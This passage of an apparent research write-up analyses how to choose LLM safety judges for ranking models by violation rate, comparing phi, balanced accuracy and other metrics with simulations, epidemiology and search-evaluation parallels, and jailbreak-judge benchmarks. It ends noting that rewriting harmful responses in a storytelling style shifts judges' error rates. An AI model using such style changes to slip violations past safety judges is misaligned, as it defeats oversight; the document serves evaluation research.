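An imperfect judge needs about $1/\text{phi}^2$ times as many responses as a perfect one to have the same chance of putting models in the wrong order. For the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, on models that break the rule 5% of the time, phi is 0.50, so the judge needs about 4 times as many responses. A small rise in this judge's FPR lowers phi as much as a fall in its TPR 3.7 times as large. If the golden set and the benchmark both have 5% violations, balanced accuracy therefore gives false alarms too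 little weight for this judge, while F1, kappa and especially accuracy give them too much.

### Earlier work on misclassification and power

Epidemiologists dealt with the same problem decades earlier when comparing disease rates between populations using imperfect diagnoses. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) starts from the same relation, $\Delta y = J \cdot \Delta x$, and points out that if the error rates are the same in both populations, misclassification never exaggerates a difference, except by chance. But it reduces statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. The paper refers to tables from 1956 that list how many times larger a sample has to be to make up for the loss. For close models, the corresponding factor is $1/\text{phi}^2$.

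In *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues (1980) warn that low sensitivity and specificity can have a "catastrophic effect" on the power to detect a change in a rate. They add that the effect may be dramatic if these values shift even slightly as the rate changes.

More recently, medical researchers have applied such calculations to automated text classifiers. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial of 2,512 patients in which the outcome is whether a patient's medical records document a certain kind of conversation. With perfect classification, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points from a base rate of 33.5%. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, the detectable difference would be larger but still under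 10 points. This is consistent with the phi formula, since phi is about 0.58 for those error rates and 5.4 divided by 0.58 is 9.3.

### The two cases again

We calculated which judge in each of Collot and colleagues' cases would rank models better. We assume that the published error rates are correct and that the models on the benchmark break the rule about as often as the responses in the golden set.

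| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: $J$ | 0.614 | 0.491 |
| Case 1: $J/\sqrt{y(1-y)}$ at 8.3% | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Case 1: $J/\sqrt{y(1-y)}$ at 2% | 1.69 | 1.76 |
| Case 2: $J$ | 0.225 | 0.200 |
| Case 2: $J/\sqrt{y(1-y)}$ at 20% | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In case 1, the two judges rank models almost equally well. Judge A's expected gaps are 25% wider, but it flags 19.6% of responses against judge B's 11.6%, and the extra noise cancels almost all of the advantage. Judge B is the better one when the true violation rate is below about 7%. On models with a rate near 2%, judge A would need about 9% more responses than judge B to do equally well, so evaluators would lose little by using any of the five metrics.

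In Case 2, judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, but judge B is clearly better at ranking models. If two models have true violation rates of 15% and 25%, judge A's expected measured rates are 5.9% and 8.1%, and judge B's are 3% and 5%. Judge A's gap is slightly wider, but with 200 responses from each model, the formula gives judge A a 19% chance of misordering them, compared with 15% for judge B. Judge A would need about 268 responses per model to bring its chance down to 15%.

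With so few flags, the two models tie in about one run in twenty. The formula effectively counts half of these ties as wrong rankings. Counting all of them as wrong, as Collot and colleagues' definition of ranking accuracy does, raises both error probabilities by two or three percentage points, but judge B's is still lower.

In Case 2, accuracy selected the better judge, while F1, macro-F1, kappa and balanced accuracy all selected the worse one. Accuracy did better here because it puts a lot of weight on false alarms, and judge B has none. This doesn't show that accuracy is a good metric in general, since it can still favour a judge that flags nothing.

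### Why specificity counts for more when violations are rare

A difference in FPR between models is especially harmful when violations are rare. Even when every model has the same FPR, false alarms make the ranking less reliable, because they add noise to each measured violation rate without adding information about how the models' true rates differ.

When models have a true violation rate of 2%, a judge that never raises a false alarm but misses 1% of violations needs about 1% more responses than a perfect judge, while one that catches every violation but flags 1% of harmless responses needs about 50% more. As violations become rarer still, misses multiply the number of responses needed by a factor that settles at $1/\text{TPR}$, so a judge that misses half of all violations and raises no false alarms never needs much more than twice as many responses as a perfect judge. The percentage increase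 caused by false alarms grows without limit, roughly in proportion to $\text{FPR}/x$, where $x$ is the true violation rate.

*Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors* (Edwards, Haynes and colleagues, 2005) reports an even stronger version of this in genetics. It covers case-control studies, which compare the genes of people diagnosed with a disease and people diagnosed as healthy. In an example based on Alzheimer's disease, with a prevalence of 2%, misdiagnosing just 1% of healthy people as patients raised the minimum number of patients needed from 486 to 921. Misdiagnosing patients as healthy barely changed that number.

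Edwards and colleagues prove that as prevalence approaches zero, the harm from false positives becomes infinite and the harm from misses disappears. In their design, false positives dilute the patient group directly, while a few missed patients barely change the large healthy group. Comparing models' violation rates is a less extreme case, and misses still do some harm there because they lose information about the models.

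All of this affects where evaluators should set the threshold when a judge gives a score. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold that maximises $J$, using labelled data separate from the golden set. Suppose a judge has three possible thresholds with these invented error rates:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
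| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The lenient threshold has the highest $J$ and therefore the highest balanced accuracy, whatever the models are like. But the number of responses needed, as a multiple of what a perfect judge would need, depends on how often the models break the rule:

| True violation rate | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | **3.4** | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 2.6 | **2.4** | 3.4 |
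| 50% | 3.2 | 2.0 | **1.8** |

Each threshold is best at one of these rates. If two models have true rates close to 3% that differ by half a percentage point, roughly as in Anthropic's comparison of Claude versions, a perfect judge would need about 6,300 independent responses from each model to keep the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 5%. The multipliers raise this to about 22,000 for the strict threshold and about 55,000 for the lenient one.

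A low FPR also limits how much the FPR can vary between models, which helps when the assumption of equal error rates fails. If a judge flags at most 1% of harmless responses on every model, its FPRs on any two models differ by at most one percentage point.

### When the models answer the same prompts

The misordering formula treats all responses as independent, but benchmarks usually send the same prompts to every model. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a violation from any model, so the two sets of labels tend to rise and fall together. This reduces the noise in the comparison. The variance of the observed gap becomes

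$$\frac{y_1(1-y_1) + y_2(1-y_2) - 2C}{n}$$

where $C$ is the covariance between the judge's labels on the two models' responses to the same prompt.

This needn't change which judge is best. Suppose that, given which responses are real violations, the judge's mistakes on one model's response are unrelated to its mistakes on the other's. Then $C$ equals $J^2 \cdot c$, where $c$ is the covariance of the true violations. For close models, the chance of a wrong order depends on $y(1-y)/J^2 - c$. Subtracting $c$ doesn't change the order of the judges, because $c$ is the same for all of them.

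Testing models on the same prompts reduces the chance of ranking them in the wrong order by a much larger proportion with a good judge than with a poor one. For example, suppose two models have true violation rates near 20% that differ by ten points, and their true violations have a correlation of 0.3. With 200 prompts, using the same ones for both models lowers the chance of a wrong order from about 0.6% to 0.1% for a perfect judge, but only from 15.4% to 14.8% for judge B in Case 2, because nearly all of the noise there comes from the judge.

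The assumption about unrelated mistakes may well be wrong. A judge that usually sees the prompt along with the response may flag a harmless answer because the question sounds dangerous. If it does so for both models, the false alarms partly cancel in the comparison and do less damage than the formula implies. At the extreme, though, a judge might decide entirely from the prompt. Its pooled $J$ and phi would both be above zero, because dangerous prompts do lead to more violations, but it would give every model the same measured rate. The pooled scores would then say nothing about its ability to rank models. (Such a judge also has unequal error rates, since its flags don't change when a model behaves better.)

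Landesberg (2026) found evidence of a similar problem in a related task. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge chose the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Landesberg attributes the gap largely to differences between prompts, which raise the overall correlation but don't help the judge choose among responses to the same prompt. Choosing responses is different from ranking models by violation rate, but in both tasks a judge's overall correlation can be higher because it recognises difficult prompts.

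### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Researchers in other fields have debated balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation for years, mostly without considering ranking. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommended the Matthews correlation over accuracy and F1 because it is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the table of outcomes. Chicco and colleagues (2021) also recommended it over balanced accuracy, mainly because balanced accuracy can be high when most of the positive predictions are wrong.

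One of their examples is a classifier with a TPR of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 on data with very few positives. At a prevalence of 1%, for instance, its balanced accuracy would be 0.97, but only one flag in six would be correct, and phi would be about 0.40. Whether the classifier is good depends on its use. For ranking models with violation rates near 1%, phi is more useful than balanced accuracy, because it implies that the ranking needs about six times as many responses as it would with a perfect judge.

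The best argument against phi is that it depends on prevalence, and Chicco and colleagues largely accept it. They write that the prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary. For example, medical researchers may choose how many healthy controls to recruit, and in such cases Chicco and colleagues think it might be best to ignore metrics that depend on prevalence. Golden sets have the same problem. If evaluators add violations until they make up 30% of the set, phi describes the judge's performance at 30% prevalence.

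For ranking models, evaluators should calculate phi at the benchmark's prevalence rather than the golden set's. They can do this by taking TPR and FPR from the golden set and estimating how often the models on the benchmark break the rule. *Mind your prevalence!* gives the formula they need, which writes the Matthews correlation as a function of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and uses it to derive a "balanced" version of the coefficient. The prevalence estimate can be rough. In the table of thresholds, an evaluator who guessed 5% when the true rate was 3% would still choose the strict threshold.

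Some of the other contributions to this debate look different when the goal is ranking:

- *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating medical image analysis, lists equal weight for the classes and insensitivity to predictive values among the features of balanced accuracy. Both are reasonable for describing a classifier, but equal weight for the two error rates is what goes wrong in Case 2.
- *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) prefers expected cost, in which users set a price for each type of error. It notes that the Matthews correlation grows in size as a system's decisions become more one-sided. For ranking, that adjustment is appropriate, because a judge that flags few responses has less noise in its measured rates.
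- *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) compares $J$ with markedness, which measures how far a classifier's positive and negative labels can be trusted. Phi is the geometric mean of the two. When classes are balanced, the threshold with the highest $J$ also has the highest markedness, but as the imbalance becomes extreme it ends up with the lowest. This is the same conflict as between the strict and lenient thresholds.

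The reason to use phi here comes from the misordering formula, and it applies only to models that are close together and that the judge treats alike. If the models are far apart, or there are enough responses to make chance errors unlikely, any judge with a reasonable $J$ will order them correctly and the choice of metric hardly matters. Phi's reputation isn't a good reason to use it. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) traced the statement that the Matthews correlation (phi) "is generally regarded as being a balanced measure" to anonymous edits on Wikipedia, and found no evidence behind it.

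### Errors in scoring the judge

So far we have treated each judge's TPR and FPR as known. In practice, evaluators estimate them from a limited number of labels. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* gives the standard binomial variances for sensitivity and specificity, and adding the two gives the standard error of $J$:

$$\text{SE}(J) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_{\text{pos}}} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_{\text{neg}}}}$$

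Here $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of violations and harmless responses in the golden set. In Case 1, which has 83 violations and 917 harmless responses, uncertainty about TPR accounts for 96% of the variance.

If we treat the two judges' estimates as independent, the difference in $J$ in Case 1 is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.073, a ratio of about 1.7. In Case 2, the difference is 0.025 with a standard error of 0.042, a ratio of about 0.6. Both ratios are below the usual threshold of two, so neither golden set is enough to conclude that judge A has the higher $J$. Case 2 would need about 2,300 violations instead of 200 to reach that threshold if the estimates stayed the same.

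This is probably too pessimistic, because both judges labelled the same responses and are likely to agree on many of them. The published totals don't show how often they agreed. Under the most favourable assumption, that judge A flagged every response that judge B flagged, plus some others, the differences would be about 2.8 standard errors in Case 1 and 1.5 in Case 2. So the evidence that judge A has the higher $J$ might be fairly strong in Case 1, but it is weak in Case 2.

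Our conclusion that judge B is the better ranker in Case 2 is similarly uncertain. The difference between 1.02 and 0.88 is only about 1.1 standard errors if we treat the judges as independent. A different sample of 1,000 responses could easily have favoured judge A on both criteria. Evaluators in this position would do better to collect more labelled violations than to debate which metric to use.

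Labelling mistakes also cause errors, and a larger golden set doesn't remove them. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that differences in prevalence and imperfect reference labels can distort popular metrics, including the Matthews correlation and $J$. This is consistent with the claim that $J$ is independent of prevalence, because that claim assumes the reference labels are correct.

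Suppose reviewers catch every real violation but also wrongly label 2% of harmless responses as violations, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. On a golden set split evenly between real violations and harmless responses, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would have an apparent $J$ of 0.78, close to the true 0.8. If only 5% of the responses were real violations, more than a quarter of the labelled violations would be harmless. The judge would correctly mark most of those as harmless, but each would count as a miss, lowering its apparent $J$ to 0.58.

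## Simulations of choosing a judge

Evaluators rarely know the true order of real models by violation rate. In a simulation, researchers set the models' violation rates and the judges' error rates, so they can check whether a metric selects the judge that ranks the models best. Collot and colleagues ran such a simulation for balanced accuracy, accuracy, F1 and macro-F1.

### The procedure

Each scenario is an imaginary choice among three judges for ranking five models:

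1. Draw a true violation rate $x$ for each of the five models, with all values from 1% to 50% equally likely.
2. Draw a TPR and an FPR for each of the three judges, independently, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely.
3. Simulate each judge's labels on a fixed number of responses from each model. The probability of a flag is the model's expected measured rate $y$, from the formula given earlier.
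4. Calculate each judge's ranking accuracy over the ten pairs of models. The judge with the highest value is the best judge for this scenario.
5. Simulate a golden set with a chosen share of violations, and simulate each judge's labels on it using the same TPR and FPR.
6. Calculate the four metrics for each judge on the golden set, and let each metric select the judge with the highest score.
7. Record whether each metric selected the best judge, and how far the selected judge's ranking accuracy falls below the best judge's.

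The simulation represents each judge as a pair of error rates and each response as a random draw, without using any text. It therefore shows what the formula for the measured rate implies once chance is added, but it doesn't test whether real judges behave as the formula assumes.

### Results

Collot and colleagues report these results from 100,000 scenarios:

| Metric | How often it selected the best judge | Average loss of ranking accuracy |
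|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

All four metrics do better than picking a judge at random, which would succeed about a third of the time. Balanced accuracy is clearly the best on both measures, and macro-F1 is second.

In the main text, Collot and colleagues describe 200 responses per model and a golden set of 800 labels, but in the appendix they attribute the same results to 2,000 responses per model and 2,000 labels. They also don't give the share of violations in the golden set for the main results. That share can't have been close to half throughout, because accuracy and balanced accuracy would then have selected almost the same judges.

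The paper also states that selecting a judge by accuracy or F1 leads to roughly 30–50% more ranking error than selecting by balanced accuracy. In the table, however, the loss is about twice as large for accuracy as for balanced accuracy, and almost three times as large for F1. The 30–50% figure does fit the share of scenarios in which each metric failed to select the best judge, which was 24.8% for balanced accuracy, 32.5% for accuracy (31% higher) and 38.3% for F1 (54% higher).

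### Variations on the main simulation

Collot and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. They first varied the share of violations in the golden set across three ranges: 30% to 70%, 5% to 20%, and 0.5% to 5%. Balanced accuracy had the smallest loss in every range, and its loss rose only slightly as violations became rarer. Accuracy's loss more than doubled from the highest range to the lowest, where accuracy had the largest loss of the four metrics.

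The simulations also varied the size of the golden set from 25 to 51,000 labels. More labels helped every metric at first, but the improvement largely stopped at about 1,000 to 2,000. With large golden sets, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy led to less than half the loss of choosing by accuracy. More labels can't close that gap because they only make the estimate of accuracy more precise, and the judge with the highest accuracy is often not the best one.

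Choosing between similar judges may take more than 2,000 labels. The simulated judges are very different. If TPR and FPR can each fall anywhere from 0 to 1, two judges differ in $J$ by 0.47 on average. The judges in the two real choices that Collot and colleagues present were much closer, and golden sets of 1,000 responses could not reliably separate them. Candidates that have already passed some quality check are likely to be similarly close.

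Finally, they varied the number of responses per model, again from 25 to 51,000. Losses fell for every metric as the number grew, and balanced accuracy remained the best. It typically selected the best judge 2 to 5 percentage points more often than F1 and macro-F1, and over 10 points more often than accuracy. Accuracy was therefore last in these runs, whereas in the main results F1 is last, six points behind accuracy. This may be because the golden set contained fewer violations in these runs, since accuracy performs worst when violations are rare.

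### Judges that are worse than chance

A judge whose TPR and FPR are both drawn from the full range has a negative $J$ half the time. In three quarters of scenarios, at least one of the three judges tends to put models in the right order and at least one tends to reverse it. Much of a metric's success therefore depends on not selecting a judge that reverses the order.

A selection rule could use only whether each judge's $J$ is above or below zero, picking at random among the judges above zero, or among all three if none are. This rule would select the judge with the highest $J$ in about 65% of scenarios. In the table, F1 did slightly worse than that and accuracy only slightly better, though the comparison is rough because chance and ties lower the published success rates.

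F1 and accuracy can both prefer a judge that is worse than chance:

- On an evenly split golden set, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.95 has an F1 of 0.63. A judge with a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.05 has an F1 of 0.60, although its $J$ is 0.40 and the other judge's is −0.05. F1 rewards the judge that flags nearly everything.
- On a golden set with 5% violations, a judge with a TPR of 0.02 and an FPR of 0.05 has an accuracy of 90.35%. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy rewards the judge that flags almost nothing.

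Balanced accuracy is below 0.5 for every judge with a negative $J$, so choosing by balanced accuracy avoids such judges whenever a better one is available, barring sampling error in the golden set. This advantage matters less in practice than in the simulation, because few evaluators would consider a judge with a negative $J$ without flipping its labels.

These mistakes also cause large losses in the simulation. A judge that completely reverses the order has a ranking accuracy of zero, so choosing it over a perfect judge lowers ranking accuracy by 1.0, while an ordinary bad choice might lower it by 0.1 or 0.2. If the losses in the table are averages over all scenarios, choosing a fully reversing judge in about 6% of them could account for F1's entire deficit against balanced accuracy.

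### Ties for the best judge

Five models make ten pairs, so ranking accuracy can take only eleven values, and judges will often tie for best. For example, suppose the five true violation rates are 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%, with 2,000 responses per model. A judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 orders all ten pairs correctly almost every time, and a judge with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 does so about 98% of the time. The two judges therefore tie on ranking accuracy in nearly every run, even though their balanced accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

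Collot and colleagues don't explain what happens when judges tie. If their program takes the first tied judge in its list, as standard software functions do, then a judge chosen using a metric could rank the models perfectly and the choice could still count as a failure. This could account for a good part of balanced accuracy's 24.8% failure rate, because a golden set of 2,000 labels usually identifies the judge with the highest $J$ when the candidates are so far apart.

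With only 200 responses per model, chance plays a larger role. The better judge in the example would put about 0.4 pairs in the wrong order on average and the weaker judge about one, so the weaker judge would sometimes make fewer errors. More of the failures are therefore likely to come from luck in the simulated ranking, and fewer from harmless ties, than with 2,000 responses.

The average loss is similarly ambiguous. Collot and colleagues define it in the appendix as an average over all scenarios, but in the caption to their results as an average over the scenarios in which the metric missed the best judge. When balanced accuracy missed the best judge, the average loss was 0.13 (slightly more than one pair in ten) under the appendix's definition, but only 0.033 under the caption's. Under the caption's definition, at least two thirds of those misses would have resulted in no loss, because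 the smallest possible nonzero loss is 0.1.

Reporting the loss over all scenarios and counting any judge tied for best as a success would remove most of this uncertainty. The order of the four metrics would probably stay the same, since the ties were the same for all of them.

### Models that break the rule often

The simulated models have an average violation rate of 25.5%, and about one in twelve has a rate below 5%. Two randomly drawn models differ by 16 percentage points on average. Most of the Claude versions in Anthropic's comparison had much lower rates that were also much closer together.

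The simulated models' violation rates averaged 25%, which favours balanced accuracy, because false alarms do relatively little harm to a ranking when violations are common. The variation with rare violations doesn't address this, since Collot and colleagues describe making them rare only in the golden set, not in the models. Metrics computed on a golden set with 2% violations were therefore used to choose judges for models that still averaged 25%. On that golden set, accuracy gives the false alarm rate 49 times as much weight as the miss rate, which is far too much for those models. It would still be too much on a benchmark with 2% violations, but by less.

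The simulation also left out the phi coefficient, which is the metric to prefer, according to the misordering formula, when models have similar violation rates. Phi would probably have done about as well as balanced accuracy in the main simulation, because it is negative for every judge with a negative $J$ and weights the error rates similarly to balanced accuracy when violations are fairly common. A useful test of phi would need rare violations and judges that are all reasonably good.

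The simulation further simplifies the judges' mistakes by assuming that each judge's TPR and FPR are the same for all five models, so it can't show how often a metric selects a judge that treats one model more harshly than another. It also assumes that responses are independent, whereas benchmarks usually give every model the same prompts.

### Accurate judges and rare violations

If every candidate instead had a TPR between 0.7 and 0.95 and an FPR between 0.02 and 0.2, $J$ would be at least 0.5, and no judge would tend to reverse the models' order. The values in the table come from applying the misordering formula to three invented judges in this range, not from a simulation.

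| | Judge K | Judge L | Judge M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| FPR | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0.885 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, 3% violations | 0.972 | 0.918 | 0.969 |
| F1, 3% violations | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Macro-F1, 3% violations | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Phi, 3% violations | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Chance of wrong order: models at 2% and 4%, 1,000 responses each | 6.1% | 12.9% | 3.9% |
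| Chance of wrong order: models at 20% and 30%, 200 responses each | 4.1% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Chance of wrong order: models at 40% and 50%, 200 responses each | 7.3% | 5.9% | 3.1% |

Balanced accuracy selects L over K, while the other four metrics select K. Choosing L is reasonable for models like those in the simulation, because it does as well as K at violation rates of 20% and 30% and slightly better at 40% and 50%. But when the models break the rule 2% and 4% of the time, L is twice as likely as K to misorder them and would need 86% more responses to match K.

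Between K and M, accuracy selects K because its FPR is slightly lower. M is the better judge at all three pairs of rates, since it catches far more violations and raises only a few more false alarms. Balanced accuracy, F1, macro-F1 and phi all select M.

If judges are accurate and violations are rare, balanced accuracy should lose much of its lead over F1 and macro-F1, and it might fall behind them. Choosing by accuracy could still lead to a poor judge, but no longer to one that flags almost nothing. All the average losses should also be smaller if the evaluators collect enough responses, because the worst mistake would be choosing a noisy judge.

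F1's good results here depend on the golden set having about the same violation rate as the benchmark. If the evaluators had added violations to raise the golden set's rate to 30%, F1 would be 0.80 for K and 0.83 for L, so they would choose L. They can avoid this problem by using phi, recalculated for a violation rate of 3%. Only a new simulation could show how often each metric would perform best across the whole range of judges.

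### Simulated errors in search-engine evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied a similar problem for longer. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), many search systems answer the same queries, and people called assessors mark the returned documents as relevant or not. A system scores well if it returns relevant documents, especially near the top of its list. An assessor corresponds to a judge and a relevant document to a violation, although a higher score is better in TREC.

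Labeling mistakes are less likely to be shared among AI models than among retrieval systems, because each model writes its own responses. When several retrieval systems return the same document, it has a single label, so any mistake in that label affects all of them.

*The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) studied a TREC project that used many queries with few labelled documents for each. It simulated assessors who make large, systematic errors, including optimistic, pessimistic, lazy and unenthusiastic types. The errors had little effect on averages but could greatly change the ranking of systems. Optimistic assessors disrupted the ranking, while pessimistic ones, who hesitate to call a document relevant, left it fairly stable.

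A pessimistic assessor is like a judge with a low FPR and a low TPR. The advantage of pessimism is expected when positives are rare, as they usually are in search. In one TREC collection, the original assessors considered about 8% of the documents relevant.

Li and Smucker (2014), in *Tolerance of Effectiveness Measures to Relevance Judging Errors*, simulated errors on two TREC collections and found that the best kind of assessor depended on the measure used to score the systems. Conservative assessors preserved the ranking of systems best under average precision and nDCG, which take account of where the relevant documents appear in a system's list. Neutral assessors preserved it best under precision at 10, the share of a system's first ten results that are relevant. Of the three measures, precision at 10 is most like a violation rate, since both are simple proportions. The best assessor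 may differ because relevant documents are much more common among the first ten results than in the whole collection, so false alarms matter less in the first ten.

They also found that more conservative assessors best preserved the ranking under average precision and nDCG, while more liberal assessors gave scores closer to the true values. Evaluators choosing a judge for violation rates face the same conflict between accurate scores and accurate rankings, because false alarms and misses can cancel in a measured rate while still adding noise to the ranking. In an earlier thesis, *Evaluating Information Retrieval Systems With Multiple Non-Expert Assessors* (Li, 2013), simulations on two datasets also favoured conservative assessors when several non-experts label each document.

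### Errors that depend on the system

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (Webber, Chandar and Carterette, 2012) comes closest to comparing equal and unequal error rates. It used 33 search systems and 48 queries from TREC. Other assessors had relabelled many of the documents for these queries, and they often disagreed with the original assessors. If we treat the original labels as correct, one group of these other assessors had a TPR of about 51% and an FPR of about 5%.

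They built two kinds of model to imitate the disagreement:

- A flip-rate model changes each label with a fixed probability that depends only on whether the original assessor marked the document as relevant. This is equivalent to a constant TPR and FPR.
- A rank-based model also takes into account how many systems returned the document and how high they placed it. Documents that many systems ranked highly are more likely to end up with a "relevant" label.

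For each model, Webber and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of simulated labels and ranked the systems with each set. They then compared these rankings with the one produced by the replacement assessors' real labels. The results below come from models fitted separately to each query:

| | Flip-rate model | Rank-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a system's score | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Kendall's tau with the replacement assessors' ranking | 0.919 | 0.867 |
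| Approximate number of misordered pairs, out of 528 | 21 | 35 |

The flip-rate model's scores were often half the correct value or less, but it lowered every system's score by a similar amount, so the ranking stayed mostly correct. The rank-based model gave much more accurate scores but a worse ranking, because its errors varied in size and direction between systems. It favoured systems that returned the same documents as most others over unusual ones, such as those with hand-written queries.

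This supports the distinction between equal and unequal error rates, since the smaller errors distorted the ranking more. An AI judge would have a comparable bias if it recognised violations more easily when they were written in the style that most models share.

The flip-rate model was also sensitive to the amount of relabelling. When Webber and colleagues estimated each query's flip rates from only 20 relevant and 20 irrelevant documents, its tau fell from 0.919 to 0.779 (roughly 58 misordered pairs). Evaluators could have the same problem if they estimate a judge's error rates separately for many groups of responses, with a few dozen labels in each.

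Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018), in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, simulated an assessor with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 labelling a search engine's top ten results for 50 queries. In truth, 40% of the engine's results were relevant. The measured share of relevant results was too high in all 10,000 runs, with an expected value of 48%. The simulation included only one search engine, so it produced no ranking. Goldberg and colleagues note separately that two engines can swap ranks if a different assessor labels each engine's results and the two assessors have different error rates.

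Goldberg and colleagues also give a real example from eBay, whose search results they measured twice, about ten days apart. The share of relevant results rose from 62.6% to 63.85%, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.011, which suggests a real improvement. An expert then rechecked 143 labels. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in the assessors' error rates, the p-value rose to 0.841 and the evidence of an improvement disappeared.

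That calculation treats the uncertainties in the two measurements as independent, even though both use error rates estimated from the same 143 labels. If the true error rates were the same both times, most of the uncertainty would cancel in the comparison, and the reported figures would give a p-value of about 0.017. But eBay used an outside company for the labelling, which may have assigned different people to the two rounds. If so, the error rates could have changed between rounds, and a single set of 143 labels can't show whether they did.

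## Judges checked against human labels

Simulations assume a judge's error rates. To measure a real judge's error rates, researchers need people to label the same responses. Several teams have done this for safety judges and found that error rates vary widely, both between judges and for the same judge on different sets of responses.

### Four judges on the same responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with responses from many models. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. One judge is a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task. The other three are small general-purpose models, which Gao prompted with a short question about whether the response complied with the harmful request.

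Gao's published figures imply that 270 of the responses were violations and 326 were harmless. We used these counts to calculate the remaining rows. (Phi-3.5-mini is a Microsoft model and has nothing to do with the phi coefficient.)

| | HarmBench classifier | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 270 | 263 | 175 | 47 | 16 |
| Harmless responses flagged, out of 326 | 52 | 41 | 3 | 2 |
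| TPR | 0.974 | 0.648 | 0.174 | 0.059 |
| FPR | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| $J$ | 0.815 | 0.522 | 0.165 | 0.053 |
| Precision | 0.835 | 0.810 | 0.940 | 0.889 |
| Accuracy | 0.901 | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.571 |
| F1 | 0.899 | 0.720 | 0.294 | 0.111 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.907 | 0.761 | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.812 | 0.541 | 0.296 | 0.155 |
| Measured violation rate | 52.9% | 36.2% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

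The true violation rate was 45.3%. Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and phi all rank the HarmBench classifier first and the other three judges in the same order. These rankings were unlikely to differ, because nearly half of the responses are violations and the classifier's $J$ is much higher than the other judges'.

If only 3% of the golden set were violations and each judge kept the same TPR and FPR, accuracy would be 0.845 for the classifier and 0.966 for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy would therefore select Qwen2.5-7B, which misses five out of six violations, and would do so whenever violations made up less than about 16% of the golden set. The other three metrics would still select the classifier at 3%. At 1%, phi would be 0.22 for the classifier and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen2.5-7B's FPR is estimated from only three false alarms. With one false alarm instead of three, its phi would be 0.25,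 and phi would select Qwen2.5-7B.

The comparison probably favors the classifier, since its developers built it for this benchmark, while Gao did not tune the prompts for the other judges. But other tests have also found very low TPRs among prompted open models. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which covers psychological safety in chatbots, Qwen3-14B detected 2% of the safety failures, and Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 detected none. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.58 for judges with simple prompts on a dataset with 21% violations, where a judge that flagged everything would have scored 0.35.

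Newer proprietary models can make the opposite mistake. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on detecting hate speech in text written by language models. It caught 92% of the hateful text (TPR), but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 18% of the text that wasn't hateful (FPR).

Even the latest models miss some violations. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) includes ten responses that people labelled harmful but the judge under study had passed with high confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. These cases were unusually hard, so the result doesn't measure either model's TPR on ordinary violations. Among the responses on which the judge under study had low confidence, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine violations and flagged 26% of the harmless responses.

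### How style changes the error rates

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the HarmBench classifier and three other judges on 100 responses from another benchmark, half of them harmful. The classifier's $J$ was 0.66, compared with 0.81 on Gao's responses.

They then had a language model rewrite the responses in other styles while keeping the content. People relabelled the rewritten responses and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy, but a storytelling style caused much larger changes:

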